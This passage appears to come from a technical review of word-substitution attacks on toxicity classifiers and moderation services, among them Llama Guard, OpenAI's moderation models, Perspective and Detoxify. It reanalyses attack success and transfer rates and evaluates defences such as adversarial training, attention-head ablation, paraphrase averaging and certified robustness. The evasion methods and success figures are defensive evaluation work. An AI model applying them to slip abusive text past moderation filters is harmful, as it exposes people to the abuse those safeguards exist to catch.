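Llama Guard missed 77% of the altered toxic comments, but it also missed 44% of the unaltered ones. OpenAI's model missed 21.68% of the altered comments, slightly less than its miss rate on the unaltered ones, so its result gives no evidence that word substitution caused the misses. Zhu and colleagues write that misses increase from the seed texts to TaeBench, which is true of every other pair in the table.

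Detoxify's increase on Jigsaw may be overstated. The two Amazon papers probably took their Jigsaw comments from the 2019 release, which Detoxify's developers also used for training. Many of the test comments may therefore have been in Detoxify's training data, which would explain why it missed so few of them before they were altered.

NeMo Guardrails has the lowest miss rates. Its 8.94% is close to the 6% that a classifier would miss if it fully agreed with TaeBench's human raters. But it also flagged far too many benign comments. The researchers tested the systems on 1,575 altered benign comments. The last column below averages the share of toxic texts each system caught and the share of benign texts it let through.

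| System | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered benign comments flagged | Average of the two correct shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older model | 21.68% | 33.40% | 72% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94% | 60.30% | 65% |
| Llama Guard | 77.22% | 3.49% | 60% |
| Detoxify | 36.20% | 81.27% | 41% |

A system that flagged 60% of all texts at random would miss 40% of the toxic ones. NeMo Guardrails misses fewer, so it does distinguish toxic texts from non-toxic ones. It isn't the most accurate of the four, though its miss rate alone would suggest that it is. Detoxify does worse than random guessing, presumably because searches picked both sets of texts to fool models trained on the same kind of data as Detoxify. Its result here is therefore weak evidence of how it handles ordinary comments.

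The corresponding results for tweets come from only 126 altered benign texts. NeMo Guardrails flagged about half of them, while the other three systems each flagged three or four.

### Counting only what the service caught first

The sound measure follows each text from its original to its altered version:

transfer rate = texts caught unaltered but missed once altered ÷ texts caught unaltered.

Overall miss rates aren't enough to calculate the transfer rate. Suppose a service misses 24 of 100 toxic texts before the attack and 22 afterwards. It may be missing 22 of the same 24 texts, so the substitutions never fooled it. Or it may now catch 22 of the texts it used to miss, because the new words are ones it recognises, and miss 20 that it used to catch. The transfer rate would then be 20 out of 76, or 26%.

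The two miss rates set limits on the transfer rate. If a is the share of texts missed before alteration and b the share missed after, the transfer rate is at least (b − a)/(1 − a), or zero if b is smaller than a. It is at most b/(1 − a), capped at 100%. The table applies these limits to TaeBench as if it contained exactly one altered version of every toxic seed text.

| System | Jigsaw: possible transfer rate | Tweets: possible transfer rate |
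|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% to 100% | 55% to 92% |
| Detoxify | 30% to 40% | 22% to 44% |
| OpenAI, older model | 0% to 29% | 15% to 48% |

TaeBench doesn't have exactly one altered version of each seed comment, so even these ranges are rough. The Jigsaw test set contained 8,909 toxic comments. If they supplied the 38,539 altered texts, each comment appears more than four times on average, and comments that are easy to alter presumably appear far more often. Other comments don't appear at all, because the local classifier missed them, the attack failed or the filter removed the result. The comments that remain are probably more blatant than average, since a classifier had to flag them first. OpenAI's model may have missed fewer than 24% of them before the attack, so the substitutions may have had an effect that doesn't show in the totals.

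A tester can avoid all this with little extra work, because TaeBench records the seed of every example. The tester also sends each seed to the service, drops the seeds that the service misses, and computes the transfer rate on the rest. When seeds have several versions, two figures are worth reporting: the average share of versions that get through, and the share of seeds with at least one version that does. The second is closer to what a determined poster could achieve, but it rises with the number of versions per seed, so the tester should report that number too.

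*HateBench* measured transfer this way in a second experiment, since the detectors had flagged all 120 of its texts. The researchers trained local models to imitate each detector, ran TextFooler on the imitations and sent each finished text to the real detector once. The transfer rate was 38% to 47% for Perspective, 25% to 33% for OpenAI's older model and 21% to 50% for TweetHate, depending on the type of imitation. For OpenAI's newer model, Becker and colleagues found 22% to 27% on the same texts but 32% to 40% on their newly generated ones. In nearly every case, these rates are less than half of those for repeated querying, so even a close imitation misses much of what a direct search would find.

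### Llama Guard 2 and the benign texts in its transfer rate

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested Llama Guard 2, the successor to the model tested in TaeBench, on altered texts that had fooled their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They report paired transfer rates, meaning how often Llama Guard 2 was right about the original text but wrong about the altered version.

| Llama Guard 2's result | Texts that fooled BERT, Jigsaw | Texts that fooled RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Texts that fooled BERT, ToxiGen | Texts that fooled RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
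|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, toxic texts | 26.3% | 18.9% | 42.2% | 30.8% |
| Transfer rate, all texts | 3.1% | 1.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy on originals | 90.5% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy on altered texts | 88.3% | 90.0% | 60.6% | 63.6% |

They call the transfer negligible based on the rates for all texts. But most of the Jigsaw texts are harmless comments, and for those a "successful" transfer means that Llama Guard 2 starts to flag them, which it rarely does. A program that labelled every text safe would have a transfer rate of zero. The rate for toxic texts is the relevant one for hidden abuse. On ToxiGen, 31% to 42% of the toxic texts that Llama Guard 2 had caught got past it once altered, which is a substantial rate for examples made against much smaller models.

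The rates for toxic Jigsaw comments are too uncertain to use. The experiments started with only 583 toxic comments, and Llama Guard 2 catches about 6.5% of such comments, so each rate is based on at most about 38 comments.

A direct attack did much more damage. With full access to Llama Guard 2, Furniturewala and Zubiaga report success on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, or 80.45%. These successes can't all be verdicts that the attack changed from right to wrong, because the model classified only about 69% of ToxiGen texts correctly to begin with. The count probably includes texts that the model already got wrong. If so, and if the 69% holds for these 2,000 texts, the model was right about only 391 of them after the attack, which must have changed the verdict on at least 72% of those it first got right.

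Even the corrected figure is about five times the highest overall transfer rate on ToxiGen, 14.6%. As in *HateBench*, a modest transfer rate is weak evidence of how well a system would withstand an attack aimed at it. Full access is also realistic here, since Meta lets people download the model. However, the paper reports no human ratings of the altered texts, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct.

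### When the service and the dataset define harm differently

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute Llama Guard 2's 6.5% to a mismatch of definitions. Its categories of unsafe content don't cover the ordinary rudeness that Jigsaw's crowd workers labelled toxic. "Only an idiot would believe this" is an insult, but it threatens nobody and attacks no group. "Safe" is therefore the correct label under Llama Guard 2's categories, but a test based on Jigsaw's labels would count it as a miss. ToxiGen's statements about minority groups fit the model's hate category much better, so the researchers used ToxiGen for their main experiments on the model.

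In TaeBench, a mismatch like this inflates the miss rate on both unaltered and altered texts. It probably accounts for some of the first Llama Guard's 44% miss rate on unaltered comments, although nobody has measured how much.

The paired measure removes most of the distortion because it drops texts that the service didn't flag before the attack. It can still overstate an attack's success. Some of the remaining texts may be rude comments that the service flagged by mistake, perhaps with scores just above its threshold. A small change would bring those scores below the threshold, and the test would count the corrected mistake as a successful attack. A substitution can also move a text outside the service's scope without making it harmless. If an attack replaces a slur against a group with a general insult, the comment is still toxic by Jigsaw's definition but may no longer be hate speech.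 Judging the altered text by the dataset's definition would then count it as an error when the service correctly applies its own policy.

Before testing any detectors, the *HateBench* researchers adopted the United Nations' definition of hate speech, looked up the definitions behind the most downloaded open-source detectors and kept only the detectors whose definitions matched. A tester who has to use an existing dataset can ask raters whether the original and altered versions of each text break the service's published policy, and count only texts where both do.

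The choice of labeller can also favour a service. On the dataset labelled by people, OpenAI's newer model had an F1 score of 0.838, slightly below TweetHate's 0.844. On the dataset that Becker and colleagues labelled with GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, the newer model scored 0.891 and TweetHate scored 0.824. They think the newer model led because both models came from OpenAI. If GPT-5-mini also judged which altered texts are still hateful, the same bias could make OpenAI's service look more robust than it is.

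### Which of these systems are still available

Most of these figures describe versions that have been withdrawn or soon will be. OpenAI shut down text-moderation-007, the version TaeBench tested, on 27 October 2025, along with the two other names it used for the older model, according to its *Deprecations* page. The results above for that model are therefore historical, and nobody can now compute its transfer rate on TaeBench.

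OpenAI's *Omni Moderation Information for Developers* still lists omni-moderation-2024-09-26, the version that Becker and colleagues attacked, as free to use within rate limits. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with Our New Multimodal Moderation Model* reports a 42% improvement over the older model it replaced on an internal test of 40 languages, but that test measures accuracy in different languages, not resistance to deliberate rewording. The sample code in OpenAI's current developer guide uses the name "omni-moderation-latest", which could refer to a different version in future, so a tester should record the dated name.

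The same guide describes a newer option that returns moderation scores together with a chatbot's reply. The scores don't stop the chatbot from writing the reply, and OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the reply to anyone. Whether an altered text gets through therefore depends on both the model and the developer's rule for acting on the scores, and testers should test the two together.

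Perspective will close at the end of December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and is offering no help with moving to another service. Nobody will be able to repeat the attacks on Perspective after it closes, but testers who already have access can still save its scores for a fixed set of original and altered texts and compare them with a replacement's scores.

Downloadable models such as Detoxify, TweetHate and Llama Guard don't disappear in this way, because anyone who keeps a copy can run the same test again. The result for NeMo Guardrails is harder to reproduce because it depended on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI hosts. When Becker and colleagues repeated the prompts from the first study, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 455 hateful texts instead of 1,079. Different labelling may explain part of that drop, but they also found that the model refused far more often. If its responses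 to those prompts have changed that much, its moderation decisions have probably changed too.

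## Hardening the classifier and attacking it again

The obvious way to fix a classifier that misses abusive texts with substituted words is to train it on such texts. This usually lowers the success rate of the attack that produced them, but it can also teach the classifier to flag odd wording in harmless texts. A tester who only reruns the old examples won't find out whether new ones would fool the retrained classifier.

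### Training on the attack's output

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the ordinary training data and gives each one the label of its seed text. Bespalov and colleagues look for the model F with the lowest average value of

L(F(x), y) + λ L(F(x′), y)

where y is the correct label, x′ is what the attack makes of x, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and λ is the weight on altered texts. For a toxic text with toxicity score s, the usual loss is −ln s. In the first section's example, "Only an idiot would believe this" scored 0.88, and replacing "idiot" with "dunce" cut that to 0.38. The losses are 0.13 and 0.97. If λ is 1, the altered text supplies most of the total, so training mainly raises its score.

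The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary data.
2. Run one attack recipe on the training texts until it has produced a chosen number of altered texts.
3. Repeat step 2 with any further recipes.
4. Mix the altered texts with the ordinary ones and continue training.

Bespalov and colleagues call this AT1 if it uses one recipe and AT2 if it uses several. They trained their AT2 model on the five attacks they had adapted from general text classification and held out ToxicTrap to test it.

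In the formula, x′ depends on the current model, but the procedure runs the attack only once, before step 4 changes the model. The classifier therefore learns to resist attacks on its earlier version. The procedure also reuses the seed's label without checking that it still fits. If an attack has turned "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks", step 4 trains the classifier to label the compliment toxic.

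### How much retraining helped

After retraining, Bespalov and colleagues attacked each model again with ToxicTrap. The F1 scores are for ordinary, unaltered texts.

| Victim model | Training | Attack success | Queries per text | Words changed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Ordinary | 99.27% | 48 | 6.8% | 0.823 |
| Binary | AT1 | 60.28% | 104 | 13.0% | 0.823 |
| Multilabel | Ordinary | 98.75% | 49 | 7.0% | 0.587 |
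| Multilabel | AT1 | 71.70% | 91 | 11.8% | 0.594 |
| Tweets | Ordinary | 72.23% | 48 | 19.4% | 0.730 |
| Tweets | AT1 | 11.17% | 75 | 33.1% | 0.738 |
| Tweets | AT2 | 6.08% | 78 | 33.2% | 0.685 |

The paper is inconsistent about which attack had the 11.17% success rate against the model trained on unknown-token attacks. Its main results list the figure under unknown-token ranking, but its appendix lists it under deletion ranking. This affects which recipe to recommend for training. Against a model trained on deletion-ranked attacks, deletion ranking succeeded 21.97% of the time. If the appendix is right, both models faced the same attack, and training on unknown-token attacks worked better. If the main results are right, the models faced different attacks, so the comparison is less fair.

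The 60% attack success rate against the binary model is still high, but retraining helped. The retrained model's F1 and recall imply that it flags about 64% of toxic comments before an attack. It would flag about 25% of all toxic comments after one, compared with 0.4% for the original model. The same figures imply that the false alarm rate on ordinary benign comments rose from about 1.0% to 1.4%, or several hundred more false alarms in a test set of this size.

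Retraining helped far more on the tweets than on the Jigsaw comments, possibly because of class balance, though nobody has tested this explanation. Most training tweets are toxic, so a model that starts labeling strange wording as toxic makes few new mistakes in training. Most Jigsaw comments are benign, so the same change would cause more mistakes there.

AT2 has the lowest attack success rate, 6.08%, but it lowered macro-averaged recall on ordinary tweets from 0.710 to 0.641. That is an average over three classes, so the individual recalls fell by about 21 points in total. If most of the loss was in the benign class, the model resists attacks partly by flagging more harmless tweets. If it was in the hateful class, the model mostly confuses hateful tweets with offensive ones, which doesn't help an attacker. The paper doesn't report recall for each class, so the success rate is hard to interpret.

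ToxicTrap is only partly an unseen attack for the AT2 model, though Bespalov and colleagues describe it as one. The five training attacks include TextFooler, which uses the same word vectors as ToxicTrap, and two attacks that misspell words much as ToxicTrap does. All five also use greedy search, like ToxicTrap. A better test would use replacements from a different source, such as the evasive vocabulary that Rusert and colleagues drew from deleted tweets.

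### False alarms caused by training

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on harmless texts. They trained DistilBERT and Detoxify on Jigsaw comments, with and without added altered texts, then tested both on stored examples from TaeBench. "Missed" is the share of altered toxic texts that the model failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of altered harmless texts that it flagged.

| Training data | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
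|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 74.99% | 56.38% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| Plus unfiltered altered toxic texts | 16.55% | 76.31% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| Plus TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| Plus TaeBench and altered benign texts | 12.66% | 65.52% | 22.80% | 20.63% |
| The same, with benign texts repeated for balance | 16.29% | 53.02% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

Training on TaeBench lowered DistilBERT's miss rate by 60 percentage points but raised its false alarm rate by 19. The training data probably explains both changes. TaeBench adds 197,734 altered toxic comments, which raises the toxic share from about 5% to 16%. More importantly, every added comment with the odd wording typical of an attack is toxic, so the classifier may learn to treat that wording as a sign of toxicity.

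Adding altered benign texts to the training data should correct this, but Zhu and colleagues had only 1,510, or one for every 131 altered toxic comments. The effect was small until they repeated the benign texts enough times to equal the number of toxic ones. DistilBERT's false alarms then fell slightly below their original level, while its misses stayed near 16%. That is the best overall result in the table for either model, although DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the altered benign texts.

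The fall in Detoxify's false-alarm rate to 3.97% is less impressive than it looks. Its five false-alarm rates match 2, 30, 29, 26 and 5 errors out of 126 texts, the number of altered benign tweets in the test data. DistilBERT's rates match error counts out of 1,575, the number of altered benign comments. The paper labels both sets of results as Jigsaw, but Detoxify's false alarms were probably measured on tweets. If so, they show little about how it handles comments, and its rates can't be fairly compared with DistilBERT's.

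F1 on the ordinary test comments changed by at most about two points, so a tester who checked only F1 on those comments would have missed the false alarms.

Filtering the training examples made little difference. Zhu and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered texts. With filtered texts, DistilBERT's miss rate was two points lower and Detoxify's was slightly higher. The small difference is less surprising given that most of the unfiltered texts were toxic anyway. On this evidence, the filter is more useful for evaluating a classifier than for training one.

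Zhu and colleagues also claim that their models are robust to unseen attacks. The test texts were new to the models, but they came from the same 25 recipes as the training texts.

### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to repair classifiers without retraining them. BERT and RoBERTa process a text in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are small components that pass information between words. They switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, ran the model on altered texts that had fooled it, and measured the loss. If the loss fell, that head had been contributing to the error. They then permanently switched off the worst heads.

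On Jigsaw, one head in each model mattered far more than any other. Accuracy on the altered texts was near zero, and switching off that head raised it by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 points for RoBERTa. Heads chosen on half of the examples worked about as well on the other half, with a difference of at most one point.

The next table compares this method, with two heads turned off, to two kinds of adversarial training. FGM shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the loss, without choosing real replacement words. The other kind adds altered texts to the training data. The table shows each method's accuracy on altered texts that had fooled the original model.

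| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads off | 66.0% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| FGM, best epoch | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Training on altered texts | 65.8% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

The best method on Jigsaw is therefore the worst on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain that the Jigsaw models rely mostly on one head, which an attack can exploit and a defender can switch off, whereas the ToxiGen models rely on many. They report that switching off heads lowered accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments by at most 0.6 points, while training on altered texts lowered it by 6 to 11.

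However, most of the altered Jigsaw texts were harmless comments that the model flagged after they were changed. Switching off a head that detects abuse would correct those errors by making the model flag fewer comments. The researchers' own check supports this reading. When they raised the share of toxic texts in the test set from 10% to 90%, RoBERTa's gain on altered comments fell from 87 points to 10. Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average of accuracy on its two classes, so extending the trend to 0% and 100% gives an estimate for each class.

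| Model and dataset | Gain on altered benign texts | Gain on altered toxic texts | Loss on unaltered toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 74 points | 0 | 21 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 97 points | 0 | 41 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 34 points | 13 points | 2 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 26 points | 40 points | None |

Ranking the datasets by how much disguised abuse the defence catches reverses the headline result. On Jigsaw, the defence recovers almost none of the disguised toxic comments, and RoBERTa's recall on undisguised ones would fall from about 63% to 21%. The reported loss in performance is small because only 8% of the test comments were toxic. On ToxiGen, the gain is modest for BERT and substantial for RoBERTa, with almost no loss. A platform worried about missed abuse should therefore not use this defence on a classifier like the Jigsaw ones.

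The same method turned off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads and raised its accuracy on 1,000 altered ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure how this affected accuracy on unaltered texts, so the gain could also come from the model becoming more likely to give one particular answer to any text.

The gains differed by the group mentioned in the text. With two heads turned off, BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments rose by 49.7 points for comments about Black people and 57.5 for those about white people. The gains of 90 points for Hindus and 100 points for people with intellectual disabilities are each based on fewer than 30 examples. On ToxiGen, statements about Native Americans gained more than 40 points with either model, while those about Chinese people and people with disabilities gained least. The researchers interpret these differences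 as a sign that particular heads are more vulnerable for some groups than for others. On Jigsaw, though, a group would also show a smaller gain if more of the altered comments about it were toxic, because the method helps only with benign comments. Separate results for toxic and benign texts within each group would show whether this explains the differences.

### Averaging over paraphrases

An attack finds one wording of a post that the classifier gets wrong. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, propose scoring several wordings. A language model rewrites each incoming post N times, the detector scores the original and all the rewrites, and the system flags the post if the average score is above the threshold.

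Suppose "The referee was a total dope last night" gets a toxicity score of 0.47, just below a threshold of 0.5, and four rewrites score 0.81, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.69. The average of all five scores is 0.66, so the system flags the post.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the altered text means the same as the original, so a faithful rewrite of one is also a rewrite of the other. The second is that the detector caught the original and is generally accurate, so it should classify most rewrites correctly. If the scores have mean μ and variance σ², and the threshold is ε, then

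probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ²/((N + 1)(μ − ε)²).

With a mean of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the bound is 80% for four rewrites and 90% for nine.

The formula assumes the scores are unrelated, which is unlikely because rewrites of one post by one language model will share many words and the same detector scores them all. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the bound in this example cannot exceed 50%, however many rewrites the system makes. The formula also only works if the rewrites' expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. A language model asked to rephrase an insult may soften it, and averaging would then make the wrong verdict more likely. *HateBench*'s paraphrase attack shows that this can happen, since it got past detectors on most texts while often removing the hate.

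Even so, the method did well in tests. The next table gives attack success rates against BERT on a dataset of Twitter rumours. The word attack replaces words with synonyms, the sentence attack uses a language model to rephrase sentences, and the mixed attack changes text at several levels.

| Defence | Misspellings | Word attack | Sentence attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
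| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| One clean-up by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Averaging over rewrites | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Averaging over rewrites and five detectors | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Most of the benefit seems to come simply from rewriting the text, since a single clean-up does nearly as well as averaging with one detector, and slightly better against the sentence attack. Using five detectors gives a clearer improvement.

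Chai and colleagues then added adversarial training and a small network that learns how to weight each score. The mixed attack, which they had left out of training, succeeded 13.2% of the time against the full system, compared with 15.4% against the rival they rank best. These results are for rumours, where swapping words doesn't remove an insult. Their hate speech test set has only 100 texts, so small differences on it would mean little.

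The system is expensive to run because it generates N rewrites of each post, then scores the original and every rewrite with M detectors, which makes M(N + 1) scores. Ten rewrites and five detectors mean 55 scores per post. A platform could save money by rewriting only posts with borderline scores, but it would then miss attacks that push the score well below that range, such as the altered "village idiot" text, which scored 0.066%.

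### Guarantees over fixed lists of synonyms

Certified robustness is a proof that no successful attack exists within a limited set of changes. The defender gives each word w a fixed list S(w) of permitted substitutes. *S-GBT* (2026) defines the goal as a classifier that correctly labels every text made by replacing any number of words with substitutes from their lists.

The median film review used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had 10³¹ permitted versions. The paper avoids checking each one by using interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each number inside the network could take.

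Suppose a tiny classifier represents "idiot" as the pair (2.0, 1.0), "fool" as (1.5, 1.2) and "dope" as (1.8, 0.4). Its raw score is the sum of the pair minus 1.5, and it flags anything above zero. The first number is always between 1.5 and 2.0 and the second between 0.4 and 1.2, so the raw score is at least 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.4. This bound proves that the classifier will flag all three words, so there is no need to score each one. In a longer text, each word has its own intervals, so the amount of computation grows with the number of words instead of the number of combinations of substitutions.

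The bound is lower than any real score because it combines the first number for "fool" with the second for "dope", and no actual word has that pair. The lowest real score is 0.7, for "dope". If the classifier subtracted 2.0 instead of 1.5, all three words would still score above zero, but the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail. A text without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep it small. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst possible loss, and widen the intervals gradually during training. Their best model was guaranteed to classify 74.2% of film reviews correctly under every permitted substitution, and a genetic search lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures. Under the same search,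 accuracy fell to 7.9% for an ordinary model of the same design and to 35.2% for one trained on random substitutions. Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each round of training take two to four times as long.

They also considered the simpler idea of making the model treat all neighbouring words as the same word. But following links from neighbour to neighbour would have merged 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

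Interval bounds suit small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to be useful on BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid the problem with randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs. The system makes many copies of a text, swaps words for random synonyms in each, and takes a vote. *CluCERT* (2025) writes the resulting classifier as

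g(w) = the class c with the highest probability that f(T(w)) = c

where f is the original classifier and T(w) is a random version of the text w.

The guarantee holds because the random versions of a post before and after an attack overlap. Suppose 90% of the random versions of a post count as toxic, and the system chooses evenly from five synonyms for each word. An attacker replaces "idiot" with "fool", whose list shares four of its five words with the list for "idiot". The overlap is then 80%, so the toxic vote can fall by at most 20 points, to 70%. After two such replacements the overlap is 64% and the toxic vote is at least 54%, still a majority. After three, the lower limit is 41%, so a toxic majority is no longer guaranteed. In practice the system estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

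Voting over random synonyms can also reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. In the rumour tests by Chai and colleagues, SAFER lowered the word attack's success rate only from 58% to 47%.

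The proofs cover only the listed changes. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight neighbours per word, so ToxicTrap, which allows 20, could choose a word outside the list. New slang is also likely to be missing from it. Their guarantee doesn't cover misspellings, insertions or deletions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extends interval bounds to swapped characters, and Chai and colleagues list a 2024 method that uses random changes to cover deletions, insertions and word order as well. None of these methods covers free paraphrase.

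Toxicity adds another difficulty because the proof assumes that every listed substitute preserves the correct label. If the list for a slur includes "embankment", the classifier can be certified only if it also flags a harmless sentence about a flood bank. If the list for "silly" includes "moronic", it has to label the insult as non-toxic. Someone would need to check the lists for abusive words by hand before a certified toxicity classifier made sense. The experiments described here used film reviews, business and product reviews, and pairs of sentences.

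### Attacking the hardened model

Stored examples exploit the old model's mistakes. A hardened model may have learned to recognise those texts while making new mistakes elsewhere, and only a new search will find them. That search should be at least as strong as the one used in training. Jia and colleagues describe earlier work on character changes in which a slower search that used more computation still fooled models trained against a fast attack.

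| Work | Attack after hardening | Stronger than the original search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bespalov and colleagues | New ToxicTrap search on each retrained model | No, greedy search again |
| Zhu and colleagues | Stored TaeBench examples | No new search |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | Stored examples that had fooled the original model | No new search |
| Chai and colleagues, full system | One set of altered texts for all the defences | No new search |
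| Jia and colleagues | New genetic search, plus certificates | Yes, the certificates cover every permitted text |

Chai and colleagues tested their simpler averaging method with four attacks, assuming that attackers know the detector. Their main text doesn't make clear whether the attacks queried the complete system, including the language model that rewrites the posts.

Among the toxicity studies, only ToxicTrap ran a new search against its retrained models, and that search was a quick one. Before retraining, beam search on the tweet model succeeded on about 64% of the texts where greedy search had failed. If it did equally well on the 94% of texts where the quick search failed against the AT2 model, the overall success rate would rise from 6% to about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, since retraining should also make beam search less successful, but Bespalov and colleagues didn't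 measure it.

The second attack also needs a larger query budget. ToxicTrap needed 104 queries per comment on the retrained binary model, more than twice as many as before, so a budget based on the first attack would cut off many searches that might have succeeded. Time is rarely a good reason to skip the test, as the new attack on that model took 59 minutes.

A tester should attack the same seed texts before and after hardening and compare recall under attack, because retraining changes which seeds the model flags. The new search should include at least one source of replacement words that the training attacks didn't use. It should also query the whole defended system, including any disabled attention heads, rewriting or voting. If the defence uses randomness, the same text can get a different score each time, which may disrupt a greedy search without making the classifier any safer. Averaging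 several scores for each candidate removes most of that noise but takes more queries.

People should then rate the successful texts again, since the share that is still toxic may have changed. The tester also needs new altered benign texts, made by running the reverse attack on the hardened model. The stored texts may not trigger the model's new false alarms, just as they may not trigger its new misses.
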